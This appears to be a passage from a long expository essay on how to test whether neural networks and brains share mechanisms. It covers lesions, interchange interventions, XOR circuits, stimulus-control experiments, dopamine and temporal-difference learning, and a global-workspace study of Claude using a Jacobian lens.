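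A lesion can also show which parts of a model produce its brain score. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) removed parameters from multilingual models and measured how much worse the models then predicted brain activity, with random removal as a control. The losses were concentrated in language-selective regions of the brain, so a general loss of signal is an unlikely explanation. However, the study intervened only on the models, so the link to the brain is still a correlation.

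### Lesions in a chip that engineers understand

Neuroscientists have relied on lesions for far longer than interpretability researchers have. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how well the method works when the right answer is known. They simulated the 6502, a chip from early home computers, while it ran three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders. They disabled its transistors one at a time and recorded which games still started.

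Some transistors turned out to be essential for only one game, but no transistor in the chip is devoted to a particular game. Each contributes to an elementary operation, such as adding two bits, and the games differ in which operations they need. The usual logic of lesion studies could therefore lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong.

The same mistake is possible with language-selective units. Ablation shows that benchmark performance depends on them, but they might do something general that text processing happens to require. Interchange interventions are less prone to this mistake because they test what a state contains. For example, overwriting the 6502's carry bit during an addition should change the sum by an amount that can be predicted from the bit's role in arithmetic, but not from a theory about its role in Donkey Kong.

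### When every algorithm fits

That advantage depends on restricting the map between states and variables. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can perfectly align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves that task. The most important assumption is that each layer retains all the information about the input.

The rough reason is that if the hidden state still contains $a$, $b$ and $c$ in some form, a flexible enough map can decode all three, calculate whatever variable the researcher's algorithm requires, substitute the swapped value, and produce a new hidden state that leads to the required answer. The network then passes the test even though it was the map that calculated the variable.

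The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that cannot do the task. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one inner variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible nonlinear map, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, so the same score on a trained model is not evidence that training produced the algorithm.

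Linear maps gave more sensible results. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But using only linear maps is justified only if the network encodes its variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some variables in other ways. They call this a dilemma and do not claim to solve it.

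Testing the nonlinear map on new material partly addresses this problem. The map's accuracy was low when the names in the test sentences differed from those used to fit it, apparently because it had memorised how to handle particular names. This resembles the leak between neighbouring sentences in brain data, and the remedy is similar. However, a map that generalises to new names could still be performing some of the computation attributed to the network.

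### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation can satisfy even strict rules. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many combinations of simpler logical operations produce XOR, such as "either but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

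Eighty-five different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and each had on average 536 consistent interpretations of what its units computed. The reverse approach starts from candidate algorithms. Both algorithms tested this way aligned perfectly with the network, in a total of 159 different ways. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

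XOR has only four possible inputs, so a network's behaviour on it does little to constrain an explanation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of interpretations, though the reduction levelled off at about four tasks. This fits Cao and Yamins's argument that harder tasks have fewer possible solutions. But a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

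Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful for predicting and controlling a network without being the only one. That may well be enough for an engineer, but not for someone who claims that a network and a brain run the same algorithm. If two incompatible algorithms both fit the network, finding one of them in the brain would not establish a match.

### Comparing mechanisms without naming them

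Two proposals from 2026 test whether networks share a mechanism without first identifying it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They make variants of each network by altering components that do not affect the task, then test whether a network's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks share a mechanism, both outcomes should be equally likely. The resulting score, *congruity*, is 1 when the outcomes are equally likely and 0 when a network's representations are always closer to those of its own variant.

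They first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting. For the task of completing a sentence with the right name, congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two, consistent with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

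This uses representational similarity better than a single score does, because the variants show how much similarity to expect when the mechanism is the same. However, choosing components to alter without changing the mechanism requires a correct circuit, and Méloux's results suggest that there may be many correct circuits. Applying the method to brains would also require variants of a brain that differ only in parts irrelevant to the task.

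*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) compares networks by their weights instead of their activations. Its measure, *tensor similarity*, does not depend on the choice of test inputs, ignores weight differences that don't change the function, and is practical for large networks. It applies to networks that multiply signals together in place of the fixed function that ordinary networks apply to each sum. Such networks compute polynomials, and two of them score 1 exactly when their polynomials are the same up to a positive factor. The measure can detect a hidden backdoor that ordinary test images never trigger.

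Tensor similarity cannot be applied to standard language models, or to a brain whose connection strengths nobody knows. It also defines sameness differently from causal abstraction. One network could compute $(a+b) \times c$ with a single hidden unit that multiplies the sum by $c$, and another could compute $ac + bc$ with two hidden units. Both compute the same polynomial, so the tensor similarity between the whole networks is 1, but an interchange intervention on the sum would work only in the first.

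## Testing the network's predictions in a brain

Experiments inside a network cannot show what a brain does. Existing brain recordings help only a little, because a modeller can adjust a network until it fits them. A more demanding test is to take a prediction from the network that nobody has checked and run the experiment on an animal or a person. The prediction may be about the response to a new stimulus, the existence of an unknown kind of neuron, the activity of cells in the middle of a circuit, or the effect of switching neurons on or off.

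### Choosing a stimulus to control the brain

An encoding model predicts a response to any stimulus, so researchers can also search for the stimulus with the highest predicted response. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo did this for macaque V4 in their 2019 paper *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*. They fitted a linear map from an image network to each recording site, then adjusted the pixels of an image to raise the predicted response. Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain responses*, describe the experiment's two goals as driving a site beyond its strongest response to natural images and driving one site while keeping the other recorded sites quiet. The synthetic images drove the typical site about 39% above its natural maximum, but control over single sites was less complete.

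This is a harder test than predicting responses to more photographs, and it can expose some false matches. Dujmović's pixel-reading networks scored as well against IT as normal networks did. But an image synthesised to excite one of them would presumably be little more than a dot in the right place, which would barely excite a neuron that responds to faces.

However, stimulus control tests only the relation between stimulus and response. Two models that compute the same response by different steps will lead to the same best stimulus. In Marr's example, the adding machine that carries and the one that counts up would both correctly predict that 99 + 99 gives the largest total of any pair of two-digit numbers.

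Grujičić and Illari add that the researchers showed how images changed V4 activity but did not test how the extra firing affected later brain areas or the monkey's recognition of objects. They also object that activity beyond the natural range may reveal little about how the neurons normally work. The first objection is more serious, because a claim about functional role needs evidence about effects as well as causes. The researchers mostly claimed that their model was useful. Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity* quotes one of them: "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful".

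In 2022, Sexton and Love worked in the opposite direction, replacing the activations in one layer of an image network with recordings from a brain area, translated by a linear map, and checking whether the network still named the object correctly. Recordings from every area along the brain's object-recognition pathway worked best in the network's late layers. Bashivan and colleagues had relied on the usual pairing of early areas with early layers and late areas with late ones. Grujičić and Illari treat this as a contradiction about which part of the network corresponds to V4.

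The two results may be compatible. One layer could best predict V4's activity as a whole, while another could make the best use of V4's information about object category. If so, neither experiment alone can determine which layer corresponds to V4.

### Driving and suppressing the language network

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) applied stimulus control to people in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*. Five participants read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. The researchers fitted a regression to predict the average response of the left-hemisphere language network from one layer of GPT2-XL, then used it to rank about 1.8 million other sentences by predicted response. They kept the top 250, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", and the bottom 250, such as "We were sitting on the couch".

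Three new participants then read the selected sentences mixed in with the original 1,000, and four read them grouped into blocks. The table gives the change in response relative to ordinary sentences.

| Sentences | Mixed (3 people) | In blocks (4 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to drive the network | +85.7% | +12.9% |
| Chosen to suppress it | −97.5% | −56.6% |

The effect had the same direction in both designs, but its size varied greatly. For individual sentences in the mixed design, predicted and measured responses correlated at 0.43. Tuckute and colleagues estimated that a perfect model could reach only 0.62, given how much the three people differed. For the ordinary sentences alone, the correlation was 0.30, against an estimated maximum of 0.39.

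The selected sentences also suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the brain responds more strongly to unusual sentences. The sentences that raised the brain's response are odd and often ungrammatical, and the ones that lowered it are plain. The team had 3,600 people rate the sentences on ten properties. Among the ordinary sentences, the brain's response correlated at −0.41 with ratings of how common a sentence was, and at −0.30 with the probability that GPT2-XL gave it. Choosing sentences only by how unusual they are might therefore have produced much of the effect. Comparing sentences chosen this way with those chosen using GPT2-XL would show how much the model's other features contribute.

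Even a clear result in GPT2-XL's favor would not show that the brain uses its mechanism rather than another. The encoding model also predicted responses to ordinary sentences well when the team replaced GPT2-XL with BERT-large, which uses the words both before and after each position. People listening to speech cannot use the later words because they have not heard them yet.

The team also rewrote random sentences step by step to raise or lower the predicted response, and showed the results to two people. The sentences meant to raise the response increased it by 57% relative to ordinary sentences, but those meant to lower it did not suppress it. The rewritten texts often resembled lists of words, which were absent from the data used to fit the regression. The failure may therefore come from the regression, in which case it is little evidence about GPT2-XL. This problem affects every test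 that relies on a fitted map.

### High-low frequency detectors

A network might also reveal a kind of neuron that neuroscientists have not thought to look for. The best-known candidate comes from *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021), which describes 15 units in an early layer of the image network InceptionV1. These units respond when one side of a small region contains fine detail (high spatial frequency) and the other side is smooth or blurred, as when a hummingbird's head feathers appear against an out-of-focus background.

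The study established what the units do in several ways:

- **Synthesis.** Images optimised to excite a unit consistently had fine detail on one side and little on the other.
- **Tuning.** When the researchers rotated an artificial pattern with two frequencies, each unit preferred a limited range of orientations. Together, the units covered the full circle.
- **Wiring.** The strongest incoming weights fell into two groups, one from units that detect fine detail and one from units that detect its absence. The units for fine detail excite the detector from one side of the region and inhibit it from the opposite side, while the units for its absence do the reverse.
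- **Use.** Of the 20 units in the next layer with the strongest connections to the detectors, eight help to detect boundaries.

Schubert and colleagues found similar units in three other networks, each about a third of the way from input to output. They suggested only that frequency detection might be common in natural vision too.

Five years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, reported neurons with a similar preference in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. They were studying which changes to an image leave a neuron's response intact, and were not looking for high-low frequency detectors.

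Researchers showed mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons, then trained a convolutional network overnight to predict each neuron's responses. They used this "digital twin" to synthesise the image predicted to excite a neuron most, plus 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but were each predicted to produce at least 85% of that response. The next day, they showed the images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons in eight animals, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the best image. Natural photographs that were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than the varied images were excited the neurons significantly less than the varied images did.

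Many neurons had a divided receptive field, the region of the image to which a neuron responds. One part could contain almost any patch cut from a particular texture, while the other had to contain a fixed pattern. The team built new images from this description alone and showed them to the mice. These images produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, compared with 31% for images in which the whole region contained shifting texture. The experiments on the animals therefore provide good support for the divided structure.

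The evidence for a link with boundaries is weaker. In 76.5% of the neurons, the part that tolerated shifts preferred higher spatial frequencies than the other part. The team then ran outlined photographs of birds through the digital twin, and replaced the bird and background with striped patterns to control their frequencies. In the twin, 99.1% of neurons preferred images containing a boundary. But the mice did not see these images, and the twin is itself a convolutional network, so the result could reflect properties of the twin as well as those of the mouse brain.

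Ding and colleagues note that the neurons they studied closely parallel high-low frequency detectors, and suggest that both may help detect boundaries. In the abstract of their 2025 preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, they had gone further and suggested that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". The published abstract omits this sentence.

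The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the study did not compare the mouse neurons with units in an image classifier. The two may also differ. In InceptionV1, the inputs to both sides of a detector depend little on the pattern's orientation. In the mouse, the low-frequency part required a specific pattern, and replacing it with random pieces of photographs reduced the response to 55%. A researcher could test the match by synthesising the same kind of varied images for the InceptionV1 units and checking whether only one side tolerates shifts, or by rotating the two-frequency patterns shown to a mouse.

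Wiring is an even better test. If these mouse neurons are wired like their counterparts in InceptionV1, each should receive input from two groups of cells, one tuned to fine detail and one to its absence. Ding and colleagues used a dataset that combines recordings from a mouse with a microscopic reconstruction of its neural connections. Neurons receiving a connection tended to tolerate more variation than the neurons sending it. But only 19 sending neurons met the study's criteria, and the researchers say they need several known inputs per receiving neuron to study how the divided structure arises.

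### Hidden units and interneurons in the retina

Internal parts are easier to compare in the retina, because anatomists know its main cell types and layers well. Light-sensitive cells pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells, whose fibres lead to the brain. Horizontal and amacrine cells modify the signals on the way. The cells between the light-sensitive cells and the ganglion cells are called *interneurons*.

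In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (2023), Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues trained three-layer convolutional networks to predict the spikes of salamander ganglion cells during natural scenes. They fitted the networks only to these spikes. They then compared the hidden units with interneurons they had recorded separately and found strong correlations.

Checking the network against interneurons is a stronger test than predicting another ganglion cell, because it could reveal that the network reproduces the retina's output through hidden signals unlike any in the tissue. The networks also reproduced effects that physiologists had discovered with artificial stimuli, although they were trained only on natural scenes. In one of these effects, a light flashes at regular intervals and then stops, and ganglion cells fire at about the time the next flash was due.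 In 2019, Tanaka and colleagues used similar networks to identify which hidden units produce such effects, and used the results to form hypotheses about the cells responsible.

The match is less surprising than it sounds, for two reasons. The modellers chose a network with about as many stages as the retina, so some of the correspondence between layers was built in. Also, comparing one interneuron with many hidden units and reporting the best match can produce a fairly high correlation by chance. Running the same search in networks that predict the ganglion cells equally well but have a different structure would show how high the best correlation tends to be when the mechanisms differ.

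Correlated activity also doesn't show that a unit and a cell have the same effect. A researcher could test this by injecting current into an amacrine cell, changing the matching unit by a corresponding amount, and comparing the changes in the real and simulated ganglion cells. This would come close to the paired interventions that researchers use to compare two networks. The retina is unusually well suited to this experiment because the tissue keeps working in a dish and its output is accessible.

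Some later work assumes the correspondence. *Classification and analysis of retinal interneurons by computational structure under natural scenes* fits two-layer networks to amacrine cells in mice. It groups the cells by the model units that drive them, and treats those units as analogous to bipolar cells. This may be a good way to generate hypotheses about cell types, but any error in the analogy would also affect the groups.

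### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

The most thoroughly tested match between an algorithm and a brain concerns learning from reward. In *temporal-difference (TD) learning*, a computer program estimates how much future reward each situation promises and corrects the estimates as events unfold. Its central quantity is the *prediction error*:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the estimated value of the situation the learner is leaving, $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the one it is entering, $r$ is the reward it receives on the way, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The learner then adds $\alpha\delta$ to $V(s)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

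Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and a drop of juice worth 1 follows. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and assume waiting for the light has a value of 0.

| Trial | Value of the light beforehand | $\delta$ when the light comes on | $\delta$ when juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | $1 - 0 = 1$ |
| Second | 0.5 | $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ | $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ |
| After long training | 1 | $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ | $1 - 1 = 0$ |
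| After long training, no juice | 1 | 0.9 | $0 - 1 = -1$ |

The error moves from the juice to the light, and becomes negative when expected juice fails to arrive. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that dopamine neurons in the monkey's midbrain follow the same pattern. Before learning, the neurons fired in a burst when juice arrived. After learning, they fired at the cue and no longer responded to the juice. When the experimenters withheld the juice, firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due.

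This resemblance was striking, but it was weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because Schultz had made the recordings before the three researchers interpreted them with the algorithm, and the inventors of TD learning had drawn on theories of animal learning. A better test came from *blocking*. Once an animal knows that one cue predicts juice, it learns little about a second cue added to the first, because the juice is no longer a surprise. In 2001 Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz found that dopamine neurons also responded little to the blocked cue, as the theory predicts.

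### Optogenetic tests

Recordings cannot show that dopamine *causes* learning, so researchers test this with *optogenetics*. They make chosen neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then switch those neurons on or off with light through an optical fibre.

In *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning* (2013), Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues applied this to blocking in rats. If the first cue has a value of 1 and the second 0, a reward of 1 gives $\delta = 1 - (1 + 0) = 0$, so the second cue should gain no value. The researchers activated dopamine neurons just as the reward arrived, which should act like a positive error. The rats later sought the reward more when they encountered the second cue alone. In another experiment, activating the neurons when an expected reward failed to arrive made reward-seeking decline more slowly. Activation at other times did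 not have these effects, so a general increase in dopamine cannot explain them.

The result could also be explained if the rats experienced the activation as extra reward, which would raise $r$ and therefore the error. The experiment shows that dopamine can cause learning of the kind the theory describes, but it does not show whether the activation added to $\delta$ directly or by increasing $r$.

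Maes, Sharpe and colleagues designed a more specific test in 2020. They asked whether the burst at a learned cue carries the prediction error or the prediction itself, $V$. The two possibilities differ in what should happen when researchers suppress the burst:

1. In *second-order conditioning*, a new cue precedes one that the rat already associates with food, and no food follows. TD learning says that the new cue gains value from the error at the start of the old cue. Suppressing the burst there should prevent this, whether the burst carries an error or a prediction.
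2. In blocking, the old cue's prediction keeps the food from being surprising. If the burst carried that prediction, suppressing it should make the food surprising again, and the rat should learn about the added cue. If the burst carries an error, blocking should survive.

Suppressing the burst prevented second-order conditioning but left blocking intact, which favours the view that the burst signals an error. As with an interchange intervention in a network, the researchers changed a state and checked whether the consequences fitted its proposed role. The parallel with an interchange intervention is incomplete, because they could suppress the burst but could not replace it with the exact error from another trial.

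Other experiments by Sharpe and colleagues, also from 2020, support a role for dopamine in learning but not the simplest version of the algorithm. The researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events followed which. The rats learned the associations, but the cues did not acquire value of their own, as they should have if dopamine signaled an error that only adds to $V(s)$. Dopamine may therefore support learning about what comes next in general, including reward.

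### The challenge from retrospective learning

In 2022 Jeong, Taylor and colleagues proposed a different algorithm in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. TD learning predicts the reward that may follow a cue. In their account, an animal instead looks back from a reward to find what reliably came before it. Suppose a bell rings 100 times, food follows 20 of the rings, and food never comes without the bell. An animal looking forward from the bell would find that food follows only 20% of the time, but one looking back from the food would find that the bell came first every time. On this view, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, and only sometimes looks like a prediction error.

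The two accounts make the same predictions for many classic experiments, so the team looked for cases where they differ. In one, mice with no experience of the task received drops of sugar water at random times without any cue. The usual TD account predicts that the dopamine response will stay high or shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. The retrospective account predicts that it will grow with experience, and it did. The team also did not find the gradual movement of the response from reward back to cue that some versions of TD learning predict.

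Defenders of TD learning have replies to both results. The response to sugar could grow for other reasons, such as mice gradually learning to recognise the sound of the dispenser. Amo, Matias and colleagues, also in 2022, did observe a gradual backward shift in mice. Whether the shift is visible may depend on the task and on how the animal represents the time between cue and reward, so its absence in one experiment is weak evidence against the whole family of TD algorithms.

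Qian, Burrell and colleagues tested the two accounts in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025). Mice learned that an odour predicted water, and the researchers then gave them extra water between trials. When the extra water came without warning, both the dopamine response to the original odour and the mice's anticipatory licking declined. When another odour preceded the extra water, neither changed. The retrospective algorithm could not account for this pattern, but TD learning could, provided that the model represented the waiting periods between trials in a suitable way. Water that comes without warning makes waiting more valuable, so the original odour brings a smaller improvement.

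TD learning specifies how to update values but not which situations an animal distinguishes, so a modeller can make it fit many results that seem to contradict it by redefining the situations. Qian and colleagues partly addressed this problem by training recurrent networks with TD learning. The networks developed representations like the ones the researchers had designed by hand.

Jeong's group has since found another pattern that textbook TD learning does not predict. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), Burke, Taylor and colleagues reported that mice learned more from each pairing of cue and reward when rewards were further apart. With ten times as long between rewards, the mice needed about a tenth as many pairings. In the usual algorithm, the modeller picks the learning rate, $\alpha$. A rate that grows with the interval would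 fit the data, but TD theory gives no reason for it to grow, whereas the retrospective account does.

As of 2026, there is strong evidence that many dopamine neurons signal something close to a TD error in many tasks, and that such signals can cause learning. The evidence that the brain runs the textbook TD algorithm is weaker.

### Distributional versions

The textbook algorithm learns a single average reward for each situation. In 2017 AI researchers introduced *distributional* reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how likely each possible reward is. This improved performance on video games. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues asked whether dopamine neurons do something similar.

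In one version, many learners each have their own estimate $V_i$ and use different learning rates for positive and negative errors, $\alpha^+$ and $\alpha^-$. Suppose that a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. An estimate stops moving, on average, when the upward and downward corrections balance:

$$\alpha^+(10 - V_i) = \alpha^- V_i, \qquad V_i = 10 \times \frac{\alpha^+}{\alpha^+ + \alpha^-}$$

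A learner with equal rates settles at 5. One that learns three times as fast from rewards that are better than predicted settles at 7.5, and one that learns three times as fast from rewards that are worse than predicted settles at 2.5. If a reward of 6 then arrives, it produces a positive prediction error in the learners at 2.5 and 5 and a negative one in the learner at 7.5. Under the textbook algorithm, all three would predict 5, so all three errors would be positive.

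Dabney and colleagues checked this against existing recordings from mice given rewards of seven different sizes. Individual dopamine neurons switched from a decrease to an increase in firing at different reward sizes. The neurons that switched at larger rewards also responded relatively more strongly to positive errors than to negative ones, as the equation requires. Simple differences in sensitivity would not predict that relationship.

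More recent evidence includes interventions. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (2025), Lowet, Zheng and colleagues recorded from the mouse striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons, while varying the average reward and its spread independently. They found that the striatum carries information about both. When they destroyed the dopamine input, the representation of the distribution became disorganised but the representation of the average survived. Two classes of striatal neuron specialised in the upper and lower parts of the distribution. The AI algorithm doesn't include this specialisation, so the researchers had to propose a new model that does.

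*Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine neurons also differ in how steeply they discount the future, so a single $\gamma$ cannot describe them all. Greenstreet and colleagues found in the same year that dopamine in the tail of the striatum signals an error about the animal's *actions*, strengthening those the animal has often repeated regardless of their value. Anyone claiming that "dopamine is a TD error" therefore needs to specify which neurons they mean and which version of the algorithm those neurons are supposed to implement.

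## Matching functional roles: the global workspace claim

The dopamine experiments identified a brain state by its causes and effects. An unexpectedly good reward triggers a dopamine burst, and the burst makes the animal learn about what came just before. These causes and effects are the state's *functional role*, which a system built from quite different parts could share. To test for a shared role, a researcher lists the state's causes and effects in one system, then checks for each of them in the other.

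Whether two states share a functional role depends on how many causes and effects are compared. Hunger and a robot vacuum cleaner's low-battery state both arise when energy runs short. Hunger makes an animal look for food, and the low-battery state makes the robot return to its charger, so the two match on this short list. But hunger also makes food smell better, grows at the sight of a meal and fades before the food has been digested, and the vacuum cleaner's state does none of this. Anyone who claims a shared role should therefore say which causes and effects are on the list, and which of them would also fit a much simpler system.

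### What the workspace does in the brain

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on its workspace paper and published three replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one, Dehaene and Naccache describe global workspace theory, which began with the psychologist Bernard Baars. In this theory, the workspace broadcasts one selected piece of information to the brain's specialist systems. These include the speech systems, which is why people can report what is in their workspace.

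Dehaene, Naccache and the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux added a proposal about the brain. They think that neurons with long fibres, most densely packed in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex, amplify the selected information and keep it active. Two signs of this are measurable:

- **Ignition.** About a quarter of a second after a stimulus that a person notices, brain activity jumps to a strong, lasting state across many areas. A stimulus too weak to notice causes a wave of activity that soon dies away. At the threshold, the same stimulus sometimes has one effect and sometimes the other.
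- **Limited capacity.** Attending to one thing can keep another out. People who are busy with a task may fail to see someone walk past in a gorilla suit. As *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) explains, when two targets appear in quick succession, the first can stop the second from igniting.

### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues began with one item on the list, availability for speech, and looked for internal states of Claude that have it. At each layer, Claude holds a list of numbers, $h$, for every token. A small change to this list changes the list at the last layer, and with it the score of every word that Claude might say. A *Jacobian* is a table of these sensitivities, which records how much each number at the last layer changes for a small change in each number at the earlier layer. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculated an average Jacobian:

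$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The average runs over a thousand prompts, every position $t$ in each prompt, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the fixed matrix that turns the last layer into token scores gives one direction, called a *lens vector*, for each token in the vocabulary. Adding a little of a token's lens vector to Claude's state makes Claude more likely, on average, to say that token now or later. The method is called the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens.

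Averaging separates what a state is about from what Claude does with it in a particular context. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three contexts, and the score of "eight" by 1.2, 0 and 0, because only the first context includes a question about legs. "Eight" gains more in the first context, but "spider" gains more on average (0.6 versus 0.4), so the lens labels the direction "spider".

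The *J-space* is harder to picture because it is not a separate part of the network. Claude's vocabulary has more tokens than the list has numbers, so combinations of lens vectors may well reach every possible state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only combinations of a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative amounts. Similarly, if a hundred arrows point in different directions across a sheet of paper, one can reach any point on the sheet by adding arrows together, but only the points on a hundred lines by using one arrow at a time. Such a sparse combination never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in Claude's state.

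To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how much of each concept's lens vector the state contains and exchange the amounts. If a state contains 4 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", they subtract 3.5 units of the "spider" vector and add 3.5 of the "ant" vector, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. A swap therefore changes the state very little when it contains hardly any of either concept.

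### Five tests of the role

Gurnee and colleagues tested five properties of conscious access, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The first is *verbal report*. Asked to think of a sport and name it, Claude said "Soccer", but it said "Rugby" after the team swapped in that concept. To test whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the state, the team derived a vector for each concept without using the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part made up only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into Claude's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

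People can also bring a thought to mind on purpose, which the paper calls *directed modulation*. The researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. As Claude wrote "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at one depth and "seven" at a later one, though neither number appeared in the text. However, mentioning a concept in the prompt could activate it almost as strongly as telling Claude to concentrate on it. In a test with 40 concepts, the concept reached the lens's top five in nearly every trial, even when Claude was told *not* to think about it. Pairs of questions about one passage provide a better sign of control. "Adjective" appeared in the lens when the researchers asked which part of speech would come next, but not when they asked for the next word, even though Claude correctly answered with an adjective.

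To test *internal reasoning*, the team used questions with an unstated middle step. Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changes the answer to 6. Over 50 such questions, the swap produced the intended answer in 70% of trials in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that Claude represents the animal before it has worked out the number, and that the swap doesn't work simply because the "spider" vector contains some "8".

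The France-to-China swap tested *flexible generalisation*, the use of one representation for many purposes. The full experiment used 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Of 192 swaps, 76 produced the right new answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had hardly detected beforehand. The method exchanges the amounts of two concepts, so it should have little effect when there is little to exchange. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, either because Claude handles small numbers outside the J-space or because its representations of them do not line up with the lens vectors.

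The remaining property, *selectivity*, is the most distinctive, because it concerns what the workspace does *not* do. The team gave Claude eight passages, each in a language that the text never named, and swapped the language's lens vector for another's. With a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
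| Name an author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say "hello" in it | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" was about equally visible in the lens in every task, so its presence alone did not determine what Claude did. When the researchers swapped the label, Claude's reports and inferences changed to match, but its automatic continuation of the passage did not change. The design has a weakness, because the researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question, and Claude could still use the Spanish words of the passage to continue it.

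A second experiment avoided this by swapping at every position. Claude tracks the length of a line of text to determine where to break it. When it was just continuing a passage, no line lengths appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When asked how long the line was, Claude answered 46 before the swap and 65 after it. When it was asked for the first letter of that number, the swap changed its answer from F to S. The unmoved line break is weak evidence alone, because there was little to swap. But together the two experiments are good evidence that Claude can use the same information by different routes.

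### How the two workspaces differ

The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position and tested Claude on fourteen kinds of task. Questions that required an unstated intermediate step became almost impossible at the highest setting, and translation, analogies and summaries also got worse. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects, hardly changed. People answer exam questions consciously, so the tasks Claude can do without the J-space differ from those people do automatically. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the match with human automaticity is only partial. They also suggest that one could define a task as automatic for a model if it does not need the J-space, but this would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition.

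Other differences concern the workspace itself.

| | Human workspace, according to the theory | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | Loops between brain areas | One pass through the layers |
| Receivers | Specialised modules | Many circuits, with no clear modules |
| Entry | Sudden and all-or-none | Sudden choice between two concepts |
| Capacity | Usually three or four items | About 25 active tokens |
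| Carrier | Neurons with long fibres | Directions in units that also carry other content |
| Earlier contents | Fade within seconds | Available from any earlier position |

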